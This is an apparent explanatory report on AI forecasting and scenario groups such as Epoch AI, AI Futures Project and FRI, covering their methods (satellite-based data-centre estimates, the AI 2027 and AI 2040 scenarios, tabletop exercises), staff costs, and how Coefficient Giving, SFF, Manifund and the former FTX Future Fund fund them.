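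Epoch AI next estimates how many chips a site has from its power. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. A chip that draws one kilowatt needs roughly 1.74 kilowatts once the rest of the server and the networking are included, so 100 megawatts of computer power would run about 57,000 such chips. Epoch AI assumes a cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt of computer power, or $3.8 billion for a 100-megawatt site.

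Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 100 megawatts could easily be anywhere between 71 and 140, and any error carries over into the estimates of chip numbers and cost. The typical error may be slightly larger than Epoch AI reports, because it adjusted its cooling model using some of the same cases it used to measure the error. The analysts have also made larger mistakes. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

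The database's omissions are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a world total. Epoch AI estimated that in December 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. It can miss smaller sites, and standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans to count. Even when the analysts know a building well, they may not know which AI company rents it.

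Epoch AI says Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for the tracker in March 2026. By November Epoch AI had published a report on a Huawei data centre in China, although most sites in the database are still American. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to model data centres. It sells the results to companies and keeps the model private, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

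### How AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but often bungle real tasks. A fictional American company called OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, builds the world's largest data centres and trains a model with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. By April 2027 a company has an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The story then splits into two endings, "race" and "slowdown". AI Futures Project later summarised its prediction as either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

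Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They say they had no particular ending in mind. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. This suggests that readers shouldn't treat the endings as equally likely.

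*AI 2027* bases its dates on separate forecasts of computing power, AI capabilities and other quantities. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits four forecasters from the company FutureSearch with independent estimates of timelines, revenue and the speed of AI progress after automation. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text to make it more engaging, and another nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, built the website.

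The year in the title of AI 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecaster spreads a lot of probability thinly over many later years. AI 2027 gained a note in November 2025, seven months after publication, to prevent misunderstandings.

According to one part of the website, over 100 people gave feedback; according to another, hundreds reviewed the text. The named reviewers include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio; Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about rapid AI progress; and many people from AI safety organisations. They read a draft but did not necessarily agree with it, and the authors decided which comments to accept. The project also offered readers $100 for any error they found, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for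 a high-quality alternative scenario.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used a more formal process for its five scenarios. It set up an independent expert group and consulted it in structured feedback sessions. This makes it easier to see who commented and when, but CFG also made the final decisions itself.

### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project published its next scenario on 9 July 2026 and says it took most of the team's time for a year. It has six authors, one of whom, Ryan Greenblatt, is not on the project's staff list. Its 17 supplements cover subjects such as checking that countries keep to an agreement, the economics of the plan, and secret AI projects.

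In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Without the deal, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030. Companies must make all their AI research public, so governments can see what is happening and dozens of firms can catch up with the leaders. The world also enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term modelled on nuclear deterrence.

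The authors compare Plan A with four other plans. TIMEWELL, a Japanese website, summarises these as sabotaging China (Plan B), using up some of the American lead to improve safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). It also reports that the authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening and consider Plan D the most likely, at 25% to 50%.

AI Futures Project gives "scenario scrutiny" as its reason for writing a policy proposal as a story. It argues that most AI policy proposals fall apart when somebody tries to describe, in plausible detail, a world in which they succeed. The writer has to say who signs the agreement, how inspectors catch cheating and what happens when a company refuses. This is a useful discipline, but the writer also controls the outcome, including the plan's success in *AI 2040*.

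Outside readers are therefore an important check. On the day of publication, one commenter on the project's blog pointed out that the scenario never considers whether the American government might take over the AI companies, though politicians could have strong reasons to. Another noticed a footnote in which world output grew by "200x orders of magnitude", evidently a mistake for 200 times.

*AI 2040* is also hard to check because it predicts the consequences of the deal it recommends. If the two governments never make the deal, nobody will find out whether those predictions were right.

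The starting date comes from the AI Futures Model, which estimates when an "Automated Coder" will exist. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. METR's time horizons help estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) an Automated Coder would require. AI Futures Project (2026) says the model's second-quarter update was late partly because of the rush to publish *AI 2040*.

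AI Futures Project does not publish a separate budget for the scenario. If each of its seven staff costs as much as a Forethought employee, based on the Forethought budget below, the whole team costs about $2.2 million a year. "Most" of that would be between $1.1 million and $2.2 million. On these assumptions, the scenario probably cost more than the LEAP grant and less than the tracker grant.

### The four-hour exercise

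AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise lasts about four hours. Its 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president, the Chinese leadership and the head of the leading AI company. Players try to do what their character would do, rather than what they themselves would prefer.

The game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, just after the American company has built its superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. The designers chose this moment because it is the last one in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, they expect governments to consider extreme measures, and results vary. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game has cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

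The exercises helped the authors write *AI 2027*, which also provides the exercises' starting point. If players keep reaching the same crisis, this may reflect something about how governments would behave, or only the situation the designers put the players in. Somebody would have to run games from different starting points to find out which.

The project had run about 35 exercises by 2025, according to its appeal on the funding website Manifund (AI Futures Project, 2025). Players included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each exercise has 8 to 14 players, so at most about 490 people had taken part, compared with about a million visitors to the *AI 2027* website. But each player spends a whole afternoon thinking about the subject, and some have influential jobs. Two players told the organisers that the exercise had led them to change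 career.

Reaching many more people this way would be expensive. Austin Chen, who approved the appeal for Manifund, understood that an expert had to run each session in person. He suggested an online version or a board game, and the project replied that it was considering both.

### Who does the work

Several of AI Futures Project's staff entered the field through fellowships or earlier jobs in AI safety. Two of its five researchers, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead, held fellowships at IAPS. Halstead also went through MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. Dean was a student at Harvard when he co-wrote *AI 2027*, and AI Futures Project describes Halstead as completing a mathematics degree. Thomas Larsen worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, and the managing director ran another AI safety fellowship.

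For people who want to join the field, the project recommends MATS, two policy fellowships (one run by RAND, the other by the nonprofit Horizon) and an online course in AI governance. These routes let talented people start serious work very early. But many new researchers also learn the subject from the same few organisations, which may partly explain why these researchers tend to share assumptions.

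LEAP uses a different kind of labour. Its first paper has 23 authors, eleven of whom worked for FRI. The others were mostly university academics, though Ezra Karger was an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Not all the authors come from the groups that worry most about AI. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, for instance, is known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly.

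People also move between these groups and the AI companies. Kokotajlo left OpenAI, Allan Dafoe moved from GovAI to Google DeepMind, and some former Epoch AI staff started Mechanize, an AI company. Former employees know how the companies make decisions, which outsiders can rarely learn. But a group that hopes to place staff at a company or hire from it has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### What a researcher costs

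Forethought gives two budgets for 2026. The smaller is $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time equivalents (FTE), or about $317,000 each. The larger is $5.1 million for 16.02 FTE, or about $318,000 each. The extra million would add roughly three people at about $324,000 each, so expanding would not lower the average cost per person.

These figures include programme expenses and overheads as well as staff costs, so average pay must be lower. GovAI's costs look similar. It spent $11.9 million in 2025 with an average staff of 35, or about $340,000 per person. That total also covers training programmes for dozens of fellows who are not in the staff count.

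Forethought's $317,000 comes to about $176 an hour for someone who works 1,800 hours a year. LEAP pays its experts somewhat more for each hour they spend on a survey. This makes sense for both sides, because a professor who wouldn't leave a university post for a think tank may still spend 44 minutes on a survey, and FRI needs only a few hours a year from each expert.

AI companies can offer staff shares as well as a salary, which no charity can match. Neel Nanda, who awards grants through Manifund, wrote that Kokotajlo was known as a whistleblower who had "tried to walk away from large amounts of money". Few people face that choice, but any group that wants staff with recent experience inside a leading company has to find people who will accept less money.

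In its 2025 funding appeal, AI Futures Project asked for $1.9 million to $4.7 million to keep working until the end of 2026 and make between zero and five job offers, depending on how much it raised. The $2.8 million difference comes to $560,000 per offer. If the new staff had started in the middle of 2025, that would be about $370,000 a year each, a little above Forethought's figure.

Commenters on the appeal disagreed about whom to hire. Chen thought the team already had plenty of researchers and would gain more from people who could write and produce for a wide audience. Nanda wanted someone with substantial experience in policy or lobbying. By September 2025, the project had raised most of what it asked for. By late 2026, its staff had grown by one researcher and one person in operations and communications.

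## Who pays, and how are grants decided?

Much of the money for this work comes from two technology fortunes. The larger belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. The other belongs to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. None of the three personally chooses most recipients. Moskovitz and Tuna rely on the staff of Coefficient Giving. Tallinn gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recruits a panel for each round to advise him on how to divide the money.

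### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directed over $1 billion that year to causes ranging from malaria to farm animals, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Just over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, so roughly four-fifths still came from one couple's foundation. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, but grants to forecasters are much smaller.

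SFF recommended $34.33 million of grants in its 2025 round, all of it from Tallinn. It has had other funders, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In SFF's round for the second half of 2023, the institute supplied $162,000 of the $341,000 recommended for AI Impacts (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations and makes small grants, many of them to individuals. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported grants totalling $982,469 to 18 recipients, an average of about $55,000. The report is too old to show the fund's present size, but it shows that some of the money came from Tallinn, who had just given the fund $675,000 through SFF. An applicant rejected by either the Long-Term Future Fund or SFF who then tried the other could therefore have been applying for Tallinn's money both times.

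Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, paid for a pilot of Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems in December 2025. Several individuals also give to Epoch AI, in amounts between $100,000 and $400,000. Some use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets donors claim the tax deduction when they pay in and recommend grants later.

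Governments mostly pay as clients. The European Commission's AI Office and a British ministry have both paid Epoch AI for consultations, but neither is on its list of donors. When governments do make grants, the money tends to go to other kinds of AI research. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project's backers include Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

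### The largest grants

The table gives some of the largest publicly listed grants to organisations that mainly produce data, forecasts or scenarios. It leaves out METR and the strategy groups. A grant without a stated term may cover several years.

| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
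| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Data-centre tracker |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
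| Forecasting Research Institute | Coefficient Giving | February 2025 | $10,080,000 | Two grants over three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Coefficient Giving | 2022, amount updated June 2023 | $6,305,675 | Two grants over three years |
| AI Futures Project | SFF | 2025 | $2,035,000 | General support, including a $500,000 matching pledge |
| Metaculus | SFF | 2025 | $750,000 | General support |

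The dates for Epoch AI come from Epoch AI itself. The *Epoch AI* page on Longterm Wiki, a website that copies funders' records, gives the two-year term of the $4.1 million grant but dates the grant to February 2025.

FRI received about $2.1 million a year under its first pair of grants and about $3.4 million a year under its second. Open Philanthropy made the first pair to support a new forecasting platform and tests of different techniques. The second pair covers estimates of existential risk, research on how to make those estimates well, and the search for early warning signs.

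Policy research attracts money on a similar scale. According to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, Open Philanthropy recommended $11.5 million over two years for that institute in 2025. Some grants are much smaller, and recipients need not be charities. Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch* records a $356,000 grant to FutureSearch, a company, for research on generating forecasting questions automatically, on the understanding that the results would be free to the public. The grant came from a forecasting programme that Coefficient Giving has since closed.

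Only one grant in the table went to a group that mainly writes scenarios, and it came from SFF. Coefficient Giving's grants in the table paid for data and for research on forecasting methods.

### One donor's share of Epoch AI's grants

Epoch AI publishes the names of its larger donors with dates and, in nearly every case, amounts. Nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026 add up to $47,845,707. All the other listed donations with a stated amount add up to $2,211,000. Coefficient Giving's share is therefore:

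$47.85 million ÷ ($47.85 million + $2.21 million) = 95.6%

This is a share of listed grants and donations, not of Epoch AI's total income. The list omits donations under $70,000 and gives no amount for the Schmidt Sciences grant. It also separates donors from paying clients, which include AI companies and investment firms. Counting the clients' fees would lower the share by an unknown amount.

The gaps in the donation data probably don't matter much. Coefficient Giving's share would fall below 90% only if the Schmidt grant and the small donations came to about $3.1 million, which is more than all the other listed donations together. The result also doesn't depend on the very large grant of October 2026, since the share is still 93% without that month's entries.

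The remaining 4% includes $600,000 that Tallinn gave Epoch AI directly in January 2025 and $646,000 that SFF gave it in 2026. If Tallinn also supplied the SFF money, as he did for the whole 2025 round, he and Coefficient Giving account for 98% of the listed total.

Epoch AI gets nearly all its donated income from Coefficient Giving. Those grants came to $8.57 million in 2025, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving directed that year, so ending them would barely change the funder's total.

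### How a programme officer decides

Coefficient Giving distinguishes two ways donors can delegate grant decisions. In a people-based approach, donors find staff they trust and defer to them, sometimes without knowing the details of a proposal. In a process-based approach, they set criteria, have several reviewers rate each proposal, and combine the ratings by a rule fixed in advance. Coefficient Giving's grants are closer to the people-based approach and SFF's to the process-based one, although both funders mix the two.

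Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. A grant usually begins when a staff member, the investigator, comes across a promising person or organisation. The investigator first talks to them, then writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they see no prospect of a grant, the process can stop before the applicant has spent much time on it. Some teams skip this stage, particularly for renewals of about the same size.

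The investigation comes next and typically takes one to three months. The potential recipient spends around 20 hours explaining what the work would achieve, what could go wrong, and how it would use larger or smaller sums. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

The investigator then writes a fuller case for a manager and senior leadership, who generally decide within two weeks. Over 99.5% of the grants that passed this third stage, called "conditional approval", have gone on to receive money, and in most of the exceptions the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone.

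The fourth stage exists because Coefficient Giving generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to a partner that holds the money and carries out legal checks. For example, Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* lists the $10.08 million as a Good Ventures award that Open Philanthropy recommended. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for American nonprofits other than universities and 40 days for foreign ones. A simple grant to an American nonprofit might therefore take two to four months from the start of the investigation.

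After payment, the investigator usually asks for an update about every six months, by phone or through a form. Most American charities do not have to write formal reports. If the recipient wants more money when the grant ends, there is a new investigation, focused on what has happened since the last one.

Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, a description of Open Philanthropy's process updated in 2017, describes a "50/40/10 rule" that limits how much a programme officer can grant without convincing senior staff. If an officer hands out $20 million, senior staff must understand and agree with the case for at least $10 million of it. For up to $8 million more, they need only be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last $2 million can fail both tests, subject to basic checks that the grants don't create risks for the funder. The percentages may have changed since, but certain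 senior staff can still make discretionary grants without the standard approval.

The reason for this trust is that an officer who knows a field well can support work that has no track record yet. Toner explained that when a person or organisation was strong enough, the funder did not want to worry too much about whether the idea looked strong. It also liked to pay for types of organisation that a field obviously lacked. Both attitudes suit forecasting, where nobody can show in advance that a new database or panel will be useful. They probably help explain how Epoch AI, a group of volunteers in 2021, had a grant of nearly $2 million by the middle of 2022.

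But the method depends heavily on whom the officer already knows. Coefficient Giving typically identifies most recipients itself and only occasionally invites open applications, so a good forecaster in Jakarta who has never met anyone in the field may not know that grants are available. Friendship between investigators and recipients is another risk in such a small field. Coefficient Giving requires investigators to disclose conflicts of interest and, depending on their severity, may bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the decision.

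### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". An applicant first needs a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the round. This is a quick award from one of about 40 people to whom SFF has given budgets. SFF puts their combined budget at about $20 million. Speculation grants are a kind of regranting, and they give applicants some money months before the main decision.

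Next, the recommenders study the applications. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, with six on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track, though all of them could recommend money for applicants in any track. Nine let SFF publish their names, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, rather than giving the applicant a single mark. The first $100,000 might keep a small group running, the next $100,000 might pay for a useful new researcher, and a further $1 million might go unspent. Economists call such a schedule a marginal utility function. Tallinn fills in a similar one for the recommenders, stating how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.

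An algorithm then combines the schedules. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund described it in 2023, the algorithm simulates the recommenders taking turns, and on each turn it gives some money to the application that recommender values most at that point. The recommenders discuss the result and their disagreements, change their numbers and run the algorithm again, until their numbers become final at the last meeting.

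Taking turns can change which applicants receive money. In an invented example, two recommenders divide $200,000 in turns of $100,000. The first gives a scenario group 10 points for its first $100,000, and the second gives it none. Both give a database 7 points for its first $100,000 and 6 for its second. The first recommender funds the scenario group and the second funds the database, so each applicant receives $100,000. If a committee averaged the points instead, the scenario group would score 5 and the database would receive the full $200,000.

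SFF says its system generally favours, by design, projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. That makes it a natural source of money for unusual or divisive work, such as a detailed story about the end of human control.

The 2025 round softened this feature slightly by adding a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated panel member whose schedule was the average of the others'. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

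The funder still has a say in grant decisions made with the algorithm. SFF had expected the three freedom recommenders to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million. The three fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million, slightly less than SFF had expected. Tallinn's ratings of the recommenders presumably contributed much to the difference. He could also adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process had not endorsed.

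### The AI Futures Project's result, line by line

AI Futures Project did better than any other applicant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The recommendation had these parts:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Main-track recommenders | $1,530,000 |
| Freedom-track recommenders | $361,000 |
| Fairness-track recommenders | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $144,000 |
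| **Total recommended** | **$2,035,000** |
| Less speculation grant already awarded | −$95,000 |
| Less matching pledge | −$500,000 |
| **Remaining grant** | **$1,440,000** |

The last line matches the $1.44 million that AI Futures Project (2025) reported receiving from SFF. Three-quarters of the recommendation came from the main track and none from the fairness track. The project would have received nothing if the process had required every group of recommenders to agree.

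A speculation grant is an advance, so SFF subtracts it from the final recommendation. If the advance is larger than the recommendation, the applicant keeps the advance. The Secure AI Project, for example, had already received $520,000 when the recommenders settled on $383,000.

Under its matching pledge, SFF would give AI Futures Project one dollar for each dollar that other donors gave by 30 June 2026, up to $500,000. The project therefore had to raise $500,000 from other donors to collect the full $2.035 million. Applicants chose whether to accept part of their money as a matching pledge, and the algorithm gave those who did a better evaluation because each SFF dollar would also bring in outside money.

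The headline amounts therefore include money that recipients get only if other donors give too. GovAI was recommended for $756,000, of which $60,000 was a speculation grant and $696,000 was a matching pledge at 25 cents on the dollar. GovAI would have to raise nearly $2.8 million from other donors to claim the full pledge. METR's $548,000 was also made up of a speculation grant and a matching pledge, but its pledge matched donations dollar for dollar.

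GovAI got nothing from the main track, $7,000 from the freedom track and $318,000 from the fairness track. The other $431,000, more than half of its recommendation, came from the simulated average, compared with only 7% for AI Futures Project. Apparently several recommenders thought moderately well of GovAI but none made it a favourite.

An extra dollar would not necessarily do the most good at the organisation with the largest recommended grant. To help other donors, SFF simulated larger budgets and published the results in its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With another $5 million to distribute, SFF would have given AI Futures Project $20,000 more. With another $15 million, it would have given AI Futures Project $220,000 more and METR $1.21 million more. The recommenders evidently wanted AI Futures Project to have about $2 million and saw much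 less use for a third million.

Nearly all of SFF's 2025 recommendations were for general support, so the money is flexible. But the whole round came to $34.33 million, spread over more than 80 recommendations. Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI was about two-thirds of that total. An organisation would struggle to employ 40 people for three years on SFF grants alone.

### Private donors and Manifund

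Most of AI Futures Project's new money came from private donors rather than SFF. In September 2025 the project reported another $3.05 million from them. With the SFF grant, the total is $4.49 million, of which private donors supplied 68%. This is close to the $4.7 million at the top of the project's request. AI Futures Project says its funding comes primarily from SFF and "a major individual donor", whom it does not name. So the best-known scenario group, like Epoch AI, relies on very few people, though they are different people.

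An individual donor can decide faster than a committee because they need nobody else's agreement. Such donors are hard to find, however, and there is no formal way to apply to them. Fame helps, and the success of *AI 2027* was a better introduction to wealthy potential donors than most think tanks ever get.

Manifund tries to make this kind of giving more open. Projects post appeals with budgets on its website, and anyone can donate or comment. Some people on the site have regranting budgets. In January 2025, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, awarded Epoch AI $200,000 to try out a new benchmark, the largest listed donation to Epoch AI through Manifund.

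Neel Nanda, a regrantor, wrote under AI Futures Project's appeal that *AI 2027* was excellent and that the team was a great place to donate. He made only a token donation because he did not expect the project to be his "comparative advantage as a regranter". Austin Chen of Manifund reasoned similarly, expecting Open Philanthropy and SFF to fund the project well. He made a small personal donation because he thought independent donors helped to diversify its income.

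A regrantor with a modest budget does more good by finding a student with an unusual idea, whom no large funder has heard of, than by adding slightly to a grant that someone else will make anyway. This makes regranting better for starting projects than for sustaining them, because once an organisation is well known, each small funder has a reason to assume that a larger one will pay.

Chen's prediction was about half right. SFF funded the project, but Coefficient Giving does not appear among the project's main funders, which include the major individual donor.

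The open appeal also drew donations from readers, including about $200 from one person. These gifts show public support, and until June 2026 they could also count towards the SFF match. But it would take 14,400 donations of $100 to equal the SFF grant.

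## How stable is the money?

Forecasting groups have lost two large funders in less than four years. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 with many of its grants unpaid. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026. That closure was more orderly, and Coefficient expected to give away about twice as much that year as the year before.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). By 1 September it had awarded $160 million.

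It worked unusually fast. In an update that June, the FTX Future Fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It had also set aside more than $100 million for over 100 regrantors, each with a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and it typically reviewed their choices within 72 hours. Several awards went to forecasting and related work:

| Recipient | Award | Purpose |
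|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, an AI research assistant |
| Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting | $2 million | Launch, with a director and a team of forecasters |
| Manifold Markets | $1 million (investment) | A prediction market that uses play money |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1 million | Three years of work on skilled immigration and AI policy |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | A repeat of its survey of AI researchers |
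| Apollo Academic Surveys | $250,000 | Surveys of experts in many academic fields |
| QURI | $200,000 | Squiggle, a programming language for estimates |

The update lists awards, so it doesn't show how much of this money the fund had paid by November. *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*, an entry in an online reference work, says the centre had received its $2 million by July. AI Impacts did run its survey in 2022. A three-year grant like the federation's would have been more at risk if the fund was paying it in instalments.

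The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

The collapse also affected groups that had never applied to FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, expecting the pause to last about a month. It was becoming more selective because it now had many more applicants and less money, partly because Meta's share price had fallen.

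Open Philanthropy kept its existing commitments and invited applications from groups that FTX had left unpaid. But some groups had to change their plans. For example, a team at Rethink Priorities that had been looking for very large projects to start decided these now seemed less relevant.

### What recipients had to return

Groups that FTX had already paid might have had to return the money, because American law sometimes lets a bankrupt company's administrators reclaim earlier payments to repay creditors. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes a window of 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. Separate rules on fraudulent transfers reach back two years, which covered the Future Fund's whole existence.

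In February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month. The request did not specifically mention the Future Fund's grantees, and The Deep Dive reported that none of them had yet received a formal demand. Reuters reported, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute, that some university researchers were still waiting for promised money while others were trying to repay theirs before anyone ordered them to.

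Some large recipients of FTX money returned all of it. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that its British and American charities, which housed several effective altruism projects, had paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money after a settlement.

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to bring claims. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a forum post that recommends consulting a lawyer, most recipients should have been safe after November 2024 unless they already faced a court complaint or had agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand commented that a six-year limit might apply there, though he doubted that anyone would pursue a small grant. Another grantee waited for the deadline to pass, then donated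 the whole grant to other charities.

The Effective Ventures and BERI settlements don't show whether the Swift Centre, QURI or the other forecasting groups had to return any money. A small group that kept its money might still have spent two years unsure whether it could safely use it. That is a serious problem for an organisation that spends mostly on salaries, because it can't get them back from its staff.

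### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had made forecasting grants for years before it announced a separate programme for them on 19 February 2024. Benjamin Tereick had led the work since 2023. The programme aimed to get decision-makers to use forecasts more and to produce accurate forecasts on questions that affected important decisions. *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024) says that the funder didn't know which types of project were most promising and planned to try several.

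The Forecasting Fund, as the programme became known, made over 30 grants totalling more than $50 million. It paid for forecasting platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to promote forecasting among people who make high-stakes decisions.

The fund's last open call for proposals asked for AI systems that could make forecasts or help people reason well. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* gave a planned budget of $8 million to $10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. The call closed in the first week of February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund. It would still evaluate the applications but expected to support fewer projects than planned, so a good proposal submitted on time could be rejected because the budget had changed.

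The fund became inactive on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

Neither notice gives a reason for the closure. Coefficient Giving may have been disappointed with the results, wanted to concentrate on AI, or preferred to have other teams make these grants. The call for proposals predicted that AI systems would soon match or beat the best human forecasters at much lower cost, which could be a reason to spend less on human forecasting. But Coefficient Giving had used the same prediction to argue for spending more on AI forecasting, so the prediction can't fully explain why the fund closed.

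The change probably matters most for forecasting that has little to do with AI. People who wanted to forecast wars or elections used to send their proposals to a team that worked only on forecasting. They now have to persuade a team with another priority, such as AI, that forecasting is the best use of its money.

QURI, which has since stopped active development, had hoped for support from the FTX Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund. Its founder wrote that they had been interested in its kind of work but "both closed fairly quickly". QURI had also found that most effective altruism funders were now concentrating on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks.

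### Who gained and who lost

Groups that work specifically on AI have done much better. Coefficient Giving granted Epoch AI $8.57 million in 2025 and $26.07 million in the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 figure includes a $22.7 million general support grant made in October, which equals nearly half of the Forecasting Fund's total giving. Coefficient Giving also gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

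Funding has grown for organisations that measure AI, study its safety or work on AI policy, especially those large enough to use millions of dollars. It has shrunk for makers of general forecasting tools, platforms that cover many subjects, and research on methods. There is no evidence that Coefficient Giving moved money from the second group to the first, and its growing budget could have paid for both.

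The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is somewhere in between. Its latest two grants, received in February 2025, cover three years, so the closure may not fully affect it until early 2028. By then, its expert panel on AI should fit easily into a fund for AI work, but its research on forecasting in general may not.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many grants to individuals, is also closing, and a new AI fund is replacing it. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers explains that many of its most exciting grants were legally complex or risked the reputation of its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. These included grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy advocacy. Many took a disproportionate amount of time, and the manager had gradually begun to avoid ideas that would be awkward for the host. New forecasting groups often start as one or two people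 with an odd idea, so the change matters more to the field than the fund's size might suggest.

### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares

The next large source of donations may be the AI companies' own shareholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge 80% of Wealth to Philanthropy* (2026) valued each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion that January, which gives:

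7 founders × $3.7 billion × 80% = $20.7 billion

The figure comes from a local organisation's briefing and is only a snapshot, since the pledge rises and falls with the value of Anthropic. Many employees also intend to give, and the company has matched some of their donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes close personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. For example, Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

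The OpenAI Foundation is already a charitable organisation and holds a large stake in OpenAI, so its giving depends on having cash rather than on a donor's decision. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that "AI resilience" is one of the foundation's big areas and that Coefficient Giving has also funded a lot of work on it.

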